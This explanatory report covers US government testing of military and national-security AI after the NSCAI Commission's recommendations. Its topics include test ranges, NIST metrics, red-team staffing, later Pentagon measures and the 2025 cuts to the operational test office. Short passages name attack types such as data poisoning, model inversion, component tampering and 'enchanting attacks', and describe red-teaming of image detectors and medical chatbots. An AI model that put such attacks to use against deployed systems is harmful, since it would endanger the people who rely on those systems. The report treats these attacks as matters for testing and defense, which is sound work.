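Simulated results are only as good as the simulation, however, and live flights are the main way to check it. Suppose a simulated drone finds its target in 90% of runs, and the real one finds it in 27 of 30 flights. The rates match, but with so few flights that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%, at the 95% confidence level. Thousands more simulated runs would not narrow that interval, so a test range needs a regular budget for live trials as well as computers.

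NSCAI noted that the physical ranges would also depend on the upgraded digital infrastructure proposed in Chapter 2 of the report, without which the department could not create testing environments that use digital twins. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), a law firm's summary, the Commission wanted the department to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025, including a common digital infrastructure. New ranges would thus have had to wait for the infrastructure or be built alongside it, and the schedule allowed less than four years.

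#### Requirements

The last of the four tasks would change Pentagon purchasing the most. The Commission wanted to rework the processes that underlie requirements for design, development and testing. Requirements set before work begins suit machine learning poorly because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may learn in the third month that the truck finder misses trucks under netting, and that a cheap infrared sensor would help more than another year of training.

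If looser requirements change every few months, someone has to record which version of the requirement applied to which version of the software, or passing a test will mean very little. Officials may also be tempted to lower a requirement because the product cannot meet it. To address this, the July memo set outer limits within which developers could adjust, which works if the limits are based on what users need, not on what the current model can do.

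#### Other requests that involved testing

Elsewhere in Chapter 7, NSCAI recommended systems whose parts check the data they receive and the data they pass on, so that one part's mistake does not spread. It also called for "aggressive stress testing" of the whole design. It proposed a sustained research program on teams of people and machines at the national security laboratories, with continuous testing by the people who would use the systems. Agencies would also have to decide how well a machine should perform compared with a human.

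One simple suggestion was to label each system with the narrow task its developers designed and tested it for. A commander who borrowed the truck finder for a desert campaign could then see that nobody had tested it in the desert.

The Commission also wanted the government to spend more on research into testing methods. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it proposed a total of up to $40 billion a year within five years for AI research and development, both civilian and military. Testing research would have been one of many areas sharing that money.

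The Commission also addressed testing outside Chapter 7. Its recommendations on autonomous weapons called for international standards of practice for developing, testing and using them, the law firm reported. Such standards would depend on agreement with other governments, including rivals that do not want to reveal how they test their weapons.

### Standards, metrics and tools from NIST

In July 2020 the Commission addressed all three of its testing recommendations to the Defense Department. In its final report, it also asked NIST, a civilian agency, to supply a set of standards, measures of performance and testing tools, and to keep the set up to date. The aim was "qualified confidence" in a model, in the data and environments that developers use to train it, and in the outcomes it predicts. NIST was to lead the AI community in this work and consult experts and users from industry, universities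 and government.

Metrics, standards and tools serve different purposes. For the truck finder, the share of trucks found is a metric. A standard would define how to measure it, including whether a truck with only its hood showing counts, how many photographs a test needs, and how to report the uncertainty in the result. A tool might be a program that runs the software on photographs the vendor has never seen and calculates the score. Without the standard, one laboratory could correctly report 90% and another 80% for the same product.

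The Commission asked for the capacity to test training data and simulators as well as finished models. A model trained on mislabeled photographs can pass a test whose photographs carry the same wrong labels, so testers need ways to measure the quality of the data. A simulator used to train a drone also needs checking, because the drone will learn the simulator's mistakes. The Commission did not explain in its summary why it wrote "qualified" here and "justified" elsewhere. Both words allow for confidence that holds only within stated limits.

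The instruction to refresh the set matters because developers train and adjust their products with public tests in mind. After a few years, a high score may show mostly that the vendor knows the test. But frequent changes make it hard to compare one year's scores with the next. NIST has to balance keeping tests fresh against keeping scores comparable, and it usually works slowly, in consultation with the people who will use its standards.

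NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires them. If the Defense Department wrote NIST's metrics into its contracts, vendors would have to meet them. The plan therefore had NIST work out how to measure AI while each department decided what result was good enough. NIST would also serve users far beyond the military, so its work was the part of the plan that could most easily apply to commercial AI.

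### Responsible-AI leads, expert advice and review

The Commission also made several proposals about who should be responsible for acting on the faults that testers find. It observed that only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead for responsible AI, while in other national security agencies the role usually went to part-time volunteers from among the staff. The Commission wanted a full-time senior official in each department or agency critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services. These officials would drive training, advise on policy, coordinate with other agencies and influence what the government buys. Their role in purchasing is the most closely connected with testing, because a contract is the best place to secure access to a vendor's model, data and test records.

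The Commission asked for a standing group of experts to advise agencies that needed help. The group would sit in the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Its members would combine expertise in AI with expertise in ethics, law, policy, economics, cognitive science or technology, including techniques for attacking AI systems. Small agencies would have gained the most. An agency that buys one AI system every two years cannot justify hiring a specialist in adversarial attacks, but it could ask the group what to look for. The group would only give advice and could not have stopped a purchase.

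The Commission also recommended "a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk AI systems", along with requirements for audits and reports, ways for people inside the agencies to raise concerns, and appeals for people affected by the systems. The review mechanism's effect would depend on who sits on it and which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission's summary leaves both open. The definition of high-risk could be narrow enough to cover only a few weapons or broad enough to include every image classifier. If program offices classified their own systems, they would often have a reason to choose a lower risk level to avoid review.

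Audits also require records made while the system runs. NSCAI reported that agencies and their overseers struggled to see what their systems were doing, and that vendors were asking the government to specify the instruments and audit records it wanted. Buyers and sellers agreed on this problem, which was rare, and fixing it cost little compared with building a test range. Requiring logs before the vendor builds the system is far cheaper than adding them later.

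### Systems that affect Americans

Chapter 8 covers the privacy, civil liberties and civil rights of people whom the government watches, screens or investigates. In *Upholding Democratic Values*, the published summary of that chapter, the Commission argued that AI systems need more continuous testing than earlier technology because models can change with new data and through interaction with other models. It added that a system may meet its requirements at one moment but stop meeting them in operation. The argument for continuously testing military systems is the same, but a failure of the truck finder puts soldiers at risk, while a failure of a border screening system often puts a traveler who has done nothing wrong at risk.

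According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Commission recommended that the government set up third-party centers to test AI used for national security wherever a system "could impact U.S. persons". "U.S. persons" is a legal term that covers American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are, along with many American companies and associations. It does not cover foreign tourists in the United States. "Could impact" is broad enough to include almost any system at an airport or border crossing, where citizens and visitors stand in the same lines.

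The proposal is narrower in other ways. It applies to national security systems, so it would not cover software that banks or employers use to assess people. The sentence that the law firm quoted provides for the centers but does not require an agency to use them before it deploys a system, or to stop if the results are bad. The commercial testbeds in the July 2020 memo were meant to find products that the military could use. Here the main concern was how a system treats the people it is used on, which an agency that wants the system to work may not examine closely.

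Davis Wright Tremaine also reported that the Commission wanted national security agencies to test their systems for risks to privacy and fairness, keep assessing their performance, and use techniques such as anonymization. The Commission also wanted Congress to require AI risk assessment reports and AI impact assessments from key agencies, including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. It classed these as public transparency measures. They differ from tests because a risk assessment describes what could go wrong and what the agency has done about it, and may be based on test results or on little more than opinion.

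The Commission wanted appeals as well as tests. It accepted that agencies cannot deploy any AI system without tolerating some false positives and false negatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that face recognition software screens a million travelers, ten of whom are on a wanted list. If it finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 1,009 people, about 1,000 of whom will be innocent. More than 99% of its alarms will be false even though it is 99.9% accurate on innocent travelers, so no realistic test result would remove the need for appeals.

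An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. The same 1,000 false alarms could arise if the software wrongly flagged 450 of 900,000 travelers (0.05%) and 550 of the other 100,000 (0.55%). Someone in the smaller group would be 11 times as likely to be stopped by mistake. The Commission cited real examples from tests of face recognition that NIST published in 2019 and from the Gender Shades project, which found various systems very accurate for white men and much less so for women and people of color, with the worst results for women of color. Testers find such gaps only if they report results group by group and have enough photographs of each group.

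The remaining proposals dealt with people's rights after an error. As Davis Wright Tremaine described them, agencies would examine whether they gave people adequate notice that AI had played a part in a decision, and how far an auditor could trace how a system reached a contested recommendation. The Attorney General would issue guidance on how agencies should protect due process when the use of AI might deprive someone of life or liberty. These proposals give testers more to check than accuracy, because a highly accurate system could still fail if nobody can reconstruct why it flagged a particular person.

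### Who would have to act

To make its requests easier to carry out, the Commission drafted executive orders for the President and legislation for Congress. Much of the testing agenda needed no new law. The Secretary of Defense could order a framework, and NIST could start work on metrics, if each had the staff and money. The table lists the action each recommendation would require in practice, including where the Commission did not specify one.

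| Recommendation | Body addressed | Kind of act needed | What testers would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2020 memo** | | | |
| Common AI testing framework | Secretary of Defense | Appointment of a lead; department guidance within six months | All types of military AI, against checkable requirements |
| Shared tools for testbeds | Secretary of Defense | Appointment of a lead; roadmap and spending | Systems in development and in use, in simulated and mixed settings |
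| Testbeds for commercial AI | Defense Department | Funding and contracts with research centers | Products on or near the market, on military tasks |
| Higher cap on laboratory infrastructure | Congress; department comptroller | Change in law; new accounts | Nothing directly; the money could pay for testbeds |
| Single budget category for software | Congress; Defense Department | Appropriation; wider pilot program | Nothing directly; the money could pay for repeated tests |
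| **Final report, Chapter 7** | | | |
| Framework and culture of continuous testing | Defense Department | Department policy | Each version of a system, before and after fielding |
| Wider access to testing tools | Defense Department | Department policy and spending | AI projects across the department |
| Updated or new live, virtual and constructive ranges | Defense Department | Spending on ranges and digital infrastructure | Whole systems, with people and other forces |
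| Reworked requirements | Defense Department | New rules for setting requirements | Systems, against requirements that suit AI |
| Standards, metrics and tools | NIST | Publication and regular updates | Models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes |
| Full-time responsible-AI leads | National security agencies and armed services | Appointments | Nothing directly; the leads would shape policy and purchasing |
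| Standing expert body | National AI Initiative Office | Creation of an advisory group | Nothing directly; advice on request |
| Review of high-risk systems | National security agencies and their overseers | Oversight policy | The most sensitive or high-risk systems |
| **Final report, Chapter 8** | | | |
| Risk and impact assessments | Congress, for agencies including the FBI and Homeland Security | Legislation | Risks and effects of the agencies' AI systems |
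| Third-party testing centers | The federal government | Creation and funding of the centers | National security AI that could affect U.S. persons |
| **Final report, autonomous weapons** | | | |
| International standards of practice | Defense Department, with other governments | International agreement | AI-enabled and autonomous weapons |

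## Who was supposed to do the testing?

The Commission doubted that the government had enough of the right people to build or run common frameworks, shared simulators and new test ranges. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, the published summary of Chapter 6, describes an "alarming talent deficit" in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and calls it the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025. But Chapter 6 is about digital staff in general, and most of its proposals would have produced programmers and data scientists, and perhaps some testers incidentally.

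### The shortage

NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) warned that the government was unprepared to "buy, build, and use" modern digital technology. The final report added that agencies should not leave all software development to contractors. The Commission argued that if an agency gets all its digital expertise from contractors, it eventually understands the technology too poorly to decide for itself what to buy.

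Testing depends on the same knowledge. If a vendor reports that its software spots 92% of trucks, someone on the government's side has to ask which photographs the vendor used, what season they were taken in, and whether the software was trained on them. Asking these questions takes less skill than building the software, but an agency with no technical staff will not think of them.

The evidence for a shortage was reasonable, though some of it was weak. The Commission contrasted more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020 with 71,000 new graduates a year. These figures came from Code.org, a group that campaigns for computer science teaching. They cover the whole economy and compare vacancies at one moment with a year's graduates. CSET's *Summary of The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* is more relevant. It uses LinkedIn data to follow technical workers between industries, and largely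 confirms the common view that the defense sector struggles to attract them. CSET, a Georgetown University center, was not entirely independent of the Commission, since its founding director, Jason Matheny, was a commissioner.

### What a red team has to know

The shortage was worst in red teaming, so Horvitz and colleagues suggested a shared red-team community. Their list of ways AI fails includes attacks that a good software engineer may never have encountered, which explains why the skill was rare. Besides corrupting training data, an attacker can work out private training data from a model's answers (model inversion), or tamper with components that a developer takes from someone else. In an "enchanting attack", the attacker lures a system that learned by trial and error into a situation of the attacker's choosing. Horvitz and colleagues also wanted a mixed group to assess risks, including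 experts in the field where the system would be used. For the truck finder, that means at least one person who knows how machine learning breaks and one who knows how army crews hide vehicles.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40 projects each need a six-person red team for six weeks a year. If every project hired its own team, the government would need 240 specialists, each with only six weeks of red-team work a year. A shared pool would need five teams, or 30 people, to cover the same work in a 48-week year.

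If each project's model is retrained monthly and also needs a one-week check each time, the pool needs ten more teams, for a total of 90 people. A pool therefore suits occasional, thorough attacks on a system, and project staff with automated tools would have to do the routine retesting.

### The Digital Service Academy

The Commission's most ambitious proposal was a new federal university, the United States Digital Service Academy, which it set out in the July 2020 memo and repeated in the final report. The academy would be modeled on the five military academies, where students pay nothing and owe service afterwards, but its graduates would become civil servants in any department that needed them.

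Students would take a core curriculum and choose a technical major such as AI, cybersecurity or computational biology. They would spend summers interning at companies and government agencies and apply for a security clearance in their second year. Anyone who came back for the third year would owe five years of service. Graduates would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale, and could reach GS-11 by the end of that service. A board drawn from several agencies would decide each year how many graduates each department could take.

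The academy's first class of 500 would arrive in the third year after Congress approved the plan. The Commission asked for $40 million over two years for administration, with the site and buildings funded separately. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO leads federal tech college initiative* reported that the Commission expected the first class to graduate by 2027. That was two years after the Commission's target date for the Defense Department to be ready for AI, so the academy could not have staffed the first round of the testing program in Chapter 7.

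At the request of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the Government Accountability Office brought federal technology chiefs and outside experts together in October 2021 to discuss the idea of an academy. According to GAO's *Digital Services* (2021), participants thought that an academy could help but that a master's program might serve agencies better than an undergraduate one, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. They also pointed out that the White House budget office uses staffing allocations to manage how many people an agency employs, so an agency at its ceiling could not take new graduates even with a bigger budget and would have to keep using contractors.

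Congress did not create the academy. In the defense act for fiscal year 2023, it set up a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" inside the Defense Department, but this is a scholarship program for students at existing universities, who must then work for the department for a period. The program hosted 24 scholars in summer 2026, according to the office of the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO, 2026).

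### The reserve corps

The National Reserve Digital Corps was for people who wanted to help the government without leaving their jobs. MeriTalk reported that vice chair Robert Work, speaking at a Brookings Institution event, described the academy as the route for people who wanted a government career and the corps as "our reserves". Corps members would work at least 38 days a year, about the same as a military reservist. About seven of them would supply the working days of one full-time employee.

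In the July 2020 version, the White House budget office would choose full-time leaders for five initial groups of reservists, called nodes. Each leader would recruit a node's members and match them with agencies that asked for help. Agencies would pay for the reservists' time, and the law would protect members' civilian jobs as it does those of military reservists. Members could receive up to $50,000 for training or to repay student loans. Some students would get full tuition in return for five years in the corps. In the final report, the Commission placed the reservists inside the agencies' own digital corps.

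The cost was modest, though the two versions seem to differ on the period it covers. The memo's figure was $16 million over two years. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the final report, also lists $16 million, but under a note that amounts are annual unless otherwise stated.

Of the Commission's talent proposals, this one came closest to the red-team pool that Horvitz and colleagues had in mind, because it would have drawn on experienced people. Four reservists could spend a two-week block trying to fool the truck finder and leave behind a list of what worked. They would be much less useful for monthly retesting. The Commission wanted reservists to teach, sort data, advise on projects and link government with industry, but it did not suggest using them for red-teaming.

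Conflicts of interest would also have been a serious difficulty, because a reservist from an AI company might have to test the employer's product or a competitor's. The memo relied on members to spot such conflicts and step aside, which would work for improving a health database but could leave a red team short of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, notes that most people able to carry out expert AI evaluations at scale work for the AI labs. A strict conflict rule would exclude many of them from testing the models they know best.

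Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced a bill in 2021 to create the corps at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other federal agencies. Congress did not pass it. The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time officers in the Army Reserve. They were to advise the Army on technology, not test it.

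### Corps inside agencies, and scholarships

The final report also recommended that departments set up their own digital corps. The model was the Army's Medical Corps, which manages doctors' careers separately because the Army's usual promotion system does not fit them. A digital corps would recruit and train specialists, set standards for them, place them in jobs across the department, and move them when a posting did not work out.

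The corps was probably the best place for a testing profession. It could have defined what an AI tester must know, certified people who knew it, and promoted them for finding faults. But the Commission did not propose a testing track. It wanted civilian job categories for software development, software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI.

Agencies acted on parts of the commission's recommendations. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, created a job category for data scientists in December 2021. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security began recruiting 50 specialists for its own AI Corps.

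Scholarships were the quickest and cheapest proposal because the programs already existed. CyberCorps pays for students to study cybersecurity if they then work for a federal, state, local or tribal government, or for a participating university. The Defense Department's SMART program does the same for science and engineering students who then work for the department. CyberCorps produced an average of 275 graduates a year between 2015 and 2019, and SMART an average of 315 between 2016 and 2019. The July 2020 memo recommended 85 more CyberCorps scholarships a year, at a cost of $6 million, and 100 more from SMART, at a cost of $7 million. That would have made both programs nearly a third larger, with more emphasis on AI.

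The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a separate body that Congress created to advise on cyber defense, wanted the same money. In a letter to House appropriators, it asked for an extra $20 million for CyberCorps, enough for about 286 more scholarships (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021). A year later, it called scholarships in other emerging technologies critical but objected to paying for them out of the CyberCorps budget (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2022).

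Scholarships in return for service also work only while agencies are hiring. When President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, CyberCorps graduates had trouble finding the government jobs their scholarships required. Students who do not serve must repay the money.

### How little of this was for testers

The funding table provides far less for testing staff than for technical staff in general. Its only entry for Chapter 7 is $21.5 million for responsible-AI leads in the national security agencies. Each agency would have one lead and two assistants, none of whom would run tests. The independent centers for testing systems that could affect Americans appear under Chapter 8, at $1.2 million. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), that pays for six people and no equipment. The table also has $25 million for AI testbeds at NIST, which is for facilities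 as much as for people.

The October 2020 training proposals were for a much wider group. The Commission backed $10 million for the Air Force's Digital University, another $10 million to teach airmen to code, and a Navy college that would enroll 40,000 people in online courses. A sailor who understands a little machine learning is more likely to notice and report a system's strange behavior, but someone else still has to design the tests needed to find out why it happened.

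### Hiring and cuts since 2021

*The Digital Corps*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had proposed a two-year fellowship for recent graduates that might recruit thousands a year. In August 2021 GSA announced the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for young technologists. Despite its name, it is a central program, not one of the departmental corps that the Commission wanted.

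The U.S. Digital Corps has remained small. Its director, Kuang, reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026) that 71 fellows from 21 agencies graduated that summer and that 87% of them, about 62 people, were staying in government full time, which is a good retention rate. The projects he described were useful, but none of them was AI testing. They were a faster version of a medical research library, new websites for a program that certifies cloud services, and a public dashboard on organ transplants.

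Congress focused on the people who buy AI. The AI Training Act, which President Biden signed in October 2022, required the White House budget office to provide AI training for federal staff who buy and manage technology. This training cost far less than an academy and should help a contracting officer ask a vendor for test results, but the act did not create any jobs for people who could check those results.

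The largest hiring effort began with President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, a progress report on the order's "National AI Talent Surge", describes a campaign to recruit and keep AI professionals across the agencies. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires, a real increase in a field where the government had few people. By comparison, one agency at GAO's 2021 roundtable had more than 2,000 unfilled jobs that called for digital skills.

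Much of this was undone in 2025. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. In February agencies began dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and so included many people from the surge. GSA closed 18F, its in-house team of software developers, in March. In November OPM director Scott Kupor put the year's federal departures at about 317,000 and new hires at about 68,000. These totals cover every kind of job and don't separate out technologists. The cuts also reached the Pentagon's operational test office and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

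In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 engineers and other technical specialists to modernize government systems and put AI to use. They would serve for up to two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. One intake of that size would be about 14 times as large as the Digital Corps class of 2026. Apart from the AI Safety Institute, which recruited its own evaluators, no program in this period set out to hire AI testers in significant numbers.

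### Can the government compete for testers?

People with these skills can earn far more in industry. The Commission accepted that the government might not match private salaries, but argued that technologists stayed away mainly because they expected, often rightly, to have little meaningful work and poor tools.

GAO's roundtable gives some support to both sides. One official said that an agency had hired AI staff before it had projects or a computing environment for them, and that most of them had left. But the same official said that fixed-term staff had left for better-paid jobs in industry when their terms ended. Others had seen staff move to agencies that paid more. Two participants said that digital staff started at GS-9, two grades above the Commission's planned starting grade for academy graduates. Good work can attract testers, but the pay gap still matters, particularly for red teamers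 whose skills AI companies also want.

Short tours are one way around the problem. In its *Federal STEM Workforce Letter*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended bringing experienced people from industry and universities into government for both short and long periods. An engineer who would not accept lower pay for a whole career might accept it for a year or two. The drawback is that people on short tours take their knowledge of past tests with them when they leave. A tester who knows how last year's truck finder failed can check in an afternoon whether the new version fails the same way, while a newcomer may have to rediscover the fault.

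Special hiring authority mainly addresses delay. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported that the average federal hire took more than three months and that a security clearance could triple that (CNAS 2019). At GAO's roundtable, one participant said hiring took nine months on average and described a senior digital hire that took 19. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, wanted agencies to fill technical jobs through the "excepted service", a legal route around the usual procedures. In December 2023 OPM let agencies hire directly for several kinds of AI job, so they could skip some of the ranking and rating of applicants. Faster hiring helps recruit candidates who would accept the salary but cannot wait. The Tech Force salaries suggest that the government can also raise pay considerably when its leaders decide to.

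The remaining option is to pay outside organizations to do the testing, as the Commission had proposed for commercial products. Research centers that work for the government can offer higher salaries and keep a team together between projects. However, GAO's participants noted that contractors keep strictly to the tasks in their contracts, whereas red teamers are most useful when they follow up something unexpected. Participants also thought that agencies should not contract out sensitive work such as data security and risk management. An agency can give a red team more freedom by paying for its time instead of a fixed list of tests. It would still need a few of its own staff who can choose the team, give it access to the system and understand what it finds.

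## What did Congress and the Defense Department do with the proposals?

Between 2021 and 2024, Congress and the Defense Department acted on much of the Commission's testing agenda, mainly by setting up an office, writing guidance and paying for software tools, but they made little of it mandatory. From 2025, the department's new leaders prioritized fast deployment and cut the office that independently oversees operational testing. Congress then ordered a department-wide framework like the one the Commission had requested in 2020, with a deadline of June 2027.

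It is often hard to tell how much of this the Commission caused. A few documents cite the Commission, but most only resemble its recommendations, and the department already had some of the same ideas. In February 2020, five months before the Commission's memo on testing, the department adopted ethical principles for AI that called for testing across a system's whole life.

### Laws and policies from 2021 to 2023

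Congress cited the Commission most directly in the defense act for fiscal year 2023, which requires the White House budget office to consider the practices in *Key Considerations* when it writes guidance on AI for federal agencies. That guidance does not cover AI in national security systems, so the citation did little for the testing of military AI.

The two earlier acts dealt with military AI directly but mostly called for studies. The act for fiscal 2021 required the Secretary of Defense to assess whether the department had enough expertise and money to ensure that its suppliers developed AI responsibly. The act for fiscal 2022 required goals and metrics for bringing AI into the department's platforms and operations. These metrics record how widely the department uses AI, but the Commission wanted to measure how well it works. The 2022 act also allowed a trial of shared data repositories,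 similar to the one the Commission wanted for its testbeds, to help companies and universities develop military AI.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, came closer to the Commission's wording in a May 2021 memo, less than three months after the final report. She committed the department to a framework for testing, verification and validation that would include real-time monitoring and user feedback. The Commission had asked for a framework with "runtime monitoring of operational behavior", in a passage that the National Academies quote. In June 2022, the department included Hicks's commitment in its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned the work to particular offices. The wording and timing suggest that the Commission influenced this plan, although the plan also grew out of the 2020 ethical principles.

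In January 2023 the department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It requires developers to test these weapons realistically and to test them again after changes, including changes that come from machine learning. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Unlike guidance, the directive binds program offices. But the first version, from 2012, already required new tests after changes to a weapon, so that rule did not come from the Commission.

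### The CDAO's test tools

In 2022 the department merged the Joint AI Center with its data office and a team of software specialists to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO. The new office inherited the center's testers and became the nearest equivalent to the lead organization the Commission had wanted. Its test frameworks cover tests of the AI model alone, the system that contains it, people and machine together, and the whole in realistic operations. The July 2020 memo had proposed almost the same order. However, program offices can generally treat the frameworks as optional guidance, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

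The CDAO also paid for shared software through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) program. Much of the code is open source. One part defines standard formats for models, data sets and metrics, so that tools from different makers work together. To test the truck finder, an engineer could load it and a set of labeled photographs once, then use one tool to blur the photographs or lower their resolution, another to attack the truck finder with altered images, and a third to look for gaps in the set of photographs. This is the reusable test harness that the Commission described, built for the same example the Commission used, object detection in images.

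Language models need different tests because their tasks often have no single correct answer. In August 2023 the department set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, and in 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI to develop a way of testing language models for military use. Scale planned to have military experts write and review questions and answers, and to withhold these from the models' developers. In a separate trial, more than 200 participants probed chatbots on two tasks in military medicine, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. The CDAO reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, though this count does not measure how serious each one was. In December 2024 the office published a toolkit to help project teams find and reduce the risks of generative AI.

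The table sets the Commission's main defense testing requests beside the closest measure that followed.

| Request | Closest measure | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing framework | Responsible-AI pathway (2022) and CDAO test frameworks | Similar wording and timing |
| Shared tools for testbeds | JATIC software | Similar purpose and design |
| Testbeds for commercial AI | Scale AI's test project; red teaming of medical chatbots | Similar purpose, different kind of tester |
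| New or updated ranges | Proving ground for autonomy and AI at Eglin Air Force Base (2022) | Similar purpose |
| Reworked requirements | A 2023 white paper on continuous testing | Similar idea, not adopted as policy |
| Steady money for testing | Trial of a single software budget category | The trial was under way before the Commission backed it |

### What outside reviewers found

The National Academies committee that studied the Air Force concluded in 2023 that Air Force project teams were improvising their testing. Most followed sound commercial practice, but each devised its own process, so the methods were inconsistent and hard to extend to more projects. The Air Force had no service-wide group of AI experts and no infrastructure of its own for testing autonomous systems. It also lacked a repeatable way to measure how well people and AI work together, which Horvitz and colleagues had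 recommended measuring in 2021.

The committee saw some progress in a community of testers that the Joint AI Center had organized, and called the Eglin proving ground an encouraging first step. Staff at Eglin were to check whether commercial products suited the Air Force and then design a test plan for those that did. The committee's main proposal was to put one general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing across the Air and Space Forces. A colonel-level commander at Eglin already served as chief of AI test and operations, but had too little authority to change how the rest of the Air Force worked.

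In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was still calling for some of the same things. Its report *Safe and Effective* recommended common, validated simulation tools so that each program would not build its own. JATIC's software is good for checking a finished image detector but does not supply a simulated battlefield. CNAS also wanted the department to turn ethical principles into measurable quantities. A tester cannot check whether a system is "equitable" until someone decides which error rates to compare, and between which groups.

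CNAS also worried about "hidden AI", meaning AI components in a system that users or testers do not know about. It suggested that contracts require vendors to disclose such components. It also advised the department to identify AI projects by the features that make them hard to test, instead of relying on a general definition of AI or on what vendors report. Under that approach, a radar upgrade that contains a neural network would get extra scrutiny even if the vendor called it signal processing.

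In an audit that ran from August 2023 to December 2025, GAO looked at weapon testing in general, of which AI is a small part. It compared the department's written policies with four practices it had found in leading companies: involving testers in early decisions, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins, and collecting user feedback throughout. The auditors also examined eight weapon programs, interviewed officials and visited a main test organization in each of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

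GAO found these practices mainly in the policies for software and for urgent purchases. The policies for major programs, and for a faster route called the "middle tier of acquisition", largely omitted them, and those two routes account for most of the department's weapons spending. GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programs had implemented the practices. In March 2023 a Pentagon test official wrote a white paper proposing that testing begin as soon as the military identifies a need, but by the time of the audit the department had not adopted this in policy or practice.

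The Defense Department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers still depended on individual programs for money to buy digital tools, the same complaint the Commission had made in 2020.

Progress on ranges was uneven. GAO reported that the Army's test command now models its vehicle ranges on computers, which lets it run far more trials than it could on the ground, including in weather the range may not have that week. The command had also staged a test that linked real and virtual equipment across the country. But in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still wanted a "credible synthetic range" for autonomous systems, where real hardware and software could operate in simulated conditions. It warned that rival countries were developing weapons faster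 than the department could build validated models of them. Testing a drone against simulations of last decade's air defenses reveals little about how it will perform against new ones.

### The cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He gave contracting officers seven days to end contractor support and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

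The size of the cut depends on what one counts. The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO counted civilian posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's totals as 126 before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterwards. A table by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, probably because it leaves out units that the order abolished. It lists 30 posts for June 2025 and 45 for January 2026, so the office regained some of its staff.

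The loss of contractors was larger than these numbers suggest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put it at 100 to 200 people. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, which run federally funded research centers. The Commission had wanted such centers to evaluate commercial AI for the department. The institute also held the office's test data, and GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to it for about two months.

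GAO reported that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Staffing fell faster, so the workload rose from about 2.1 programs per civilian post before the order (265 programs and 126 posts) to about 3.8 in January 2026 (173 programs and 45 posts). These ratios are rough because they include some administrative posts and exclude contractors. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO did not report any case of this happening.

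Two of the changes could affect AI in particular. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office closed a directorate that handled emerging technologies. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight. The middle tier suits software-heavy prototypes, and staff feared the services could use it to avoid operational tests.

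The critics' main concern was independence. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that program managers and builders may not admit when a test was inadequate, and that the services' own test centers may lack the influence to get faults fixed. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order reckless. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Hegseth to reverse it, saying it would cost lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

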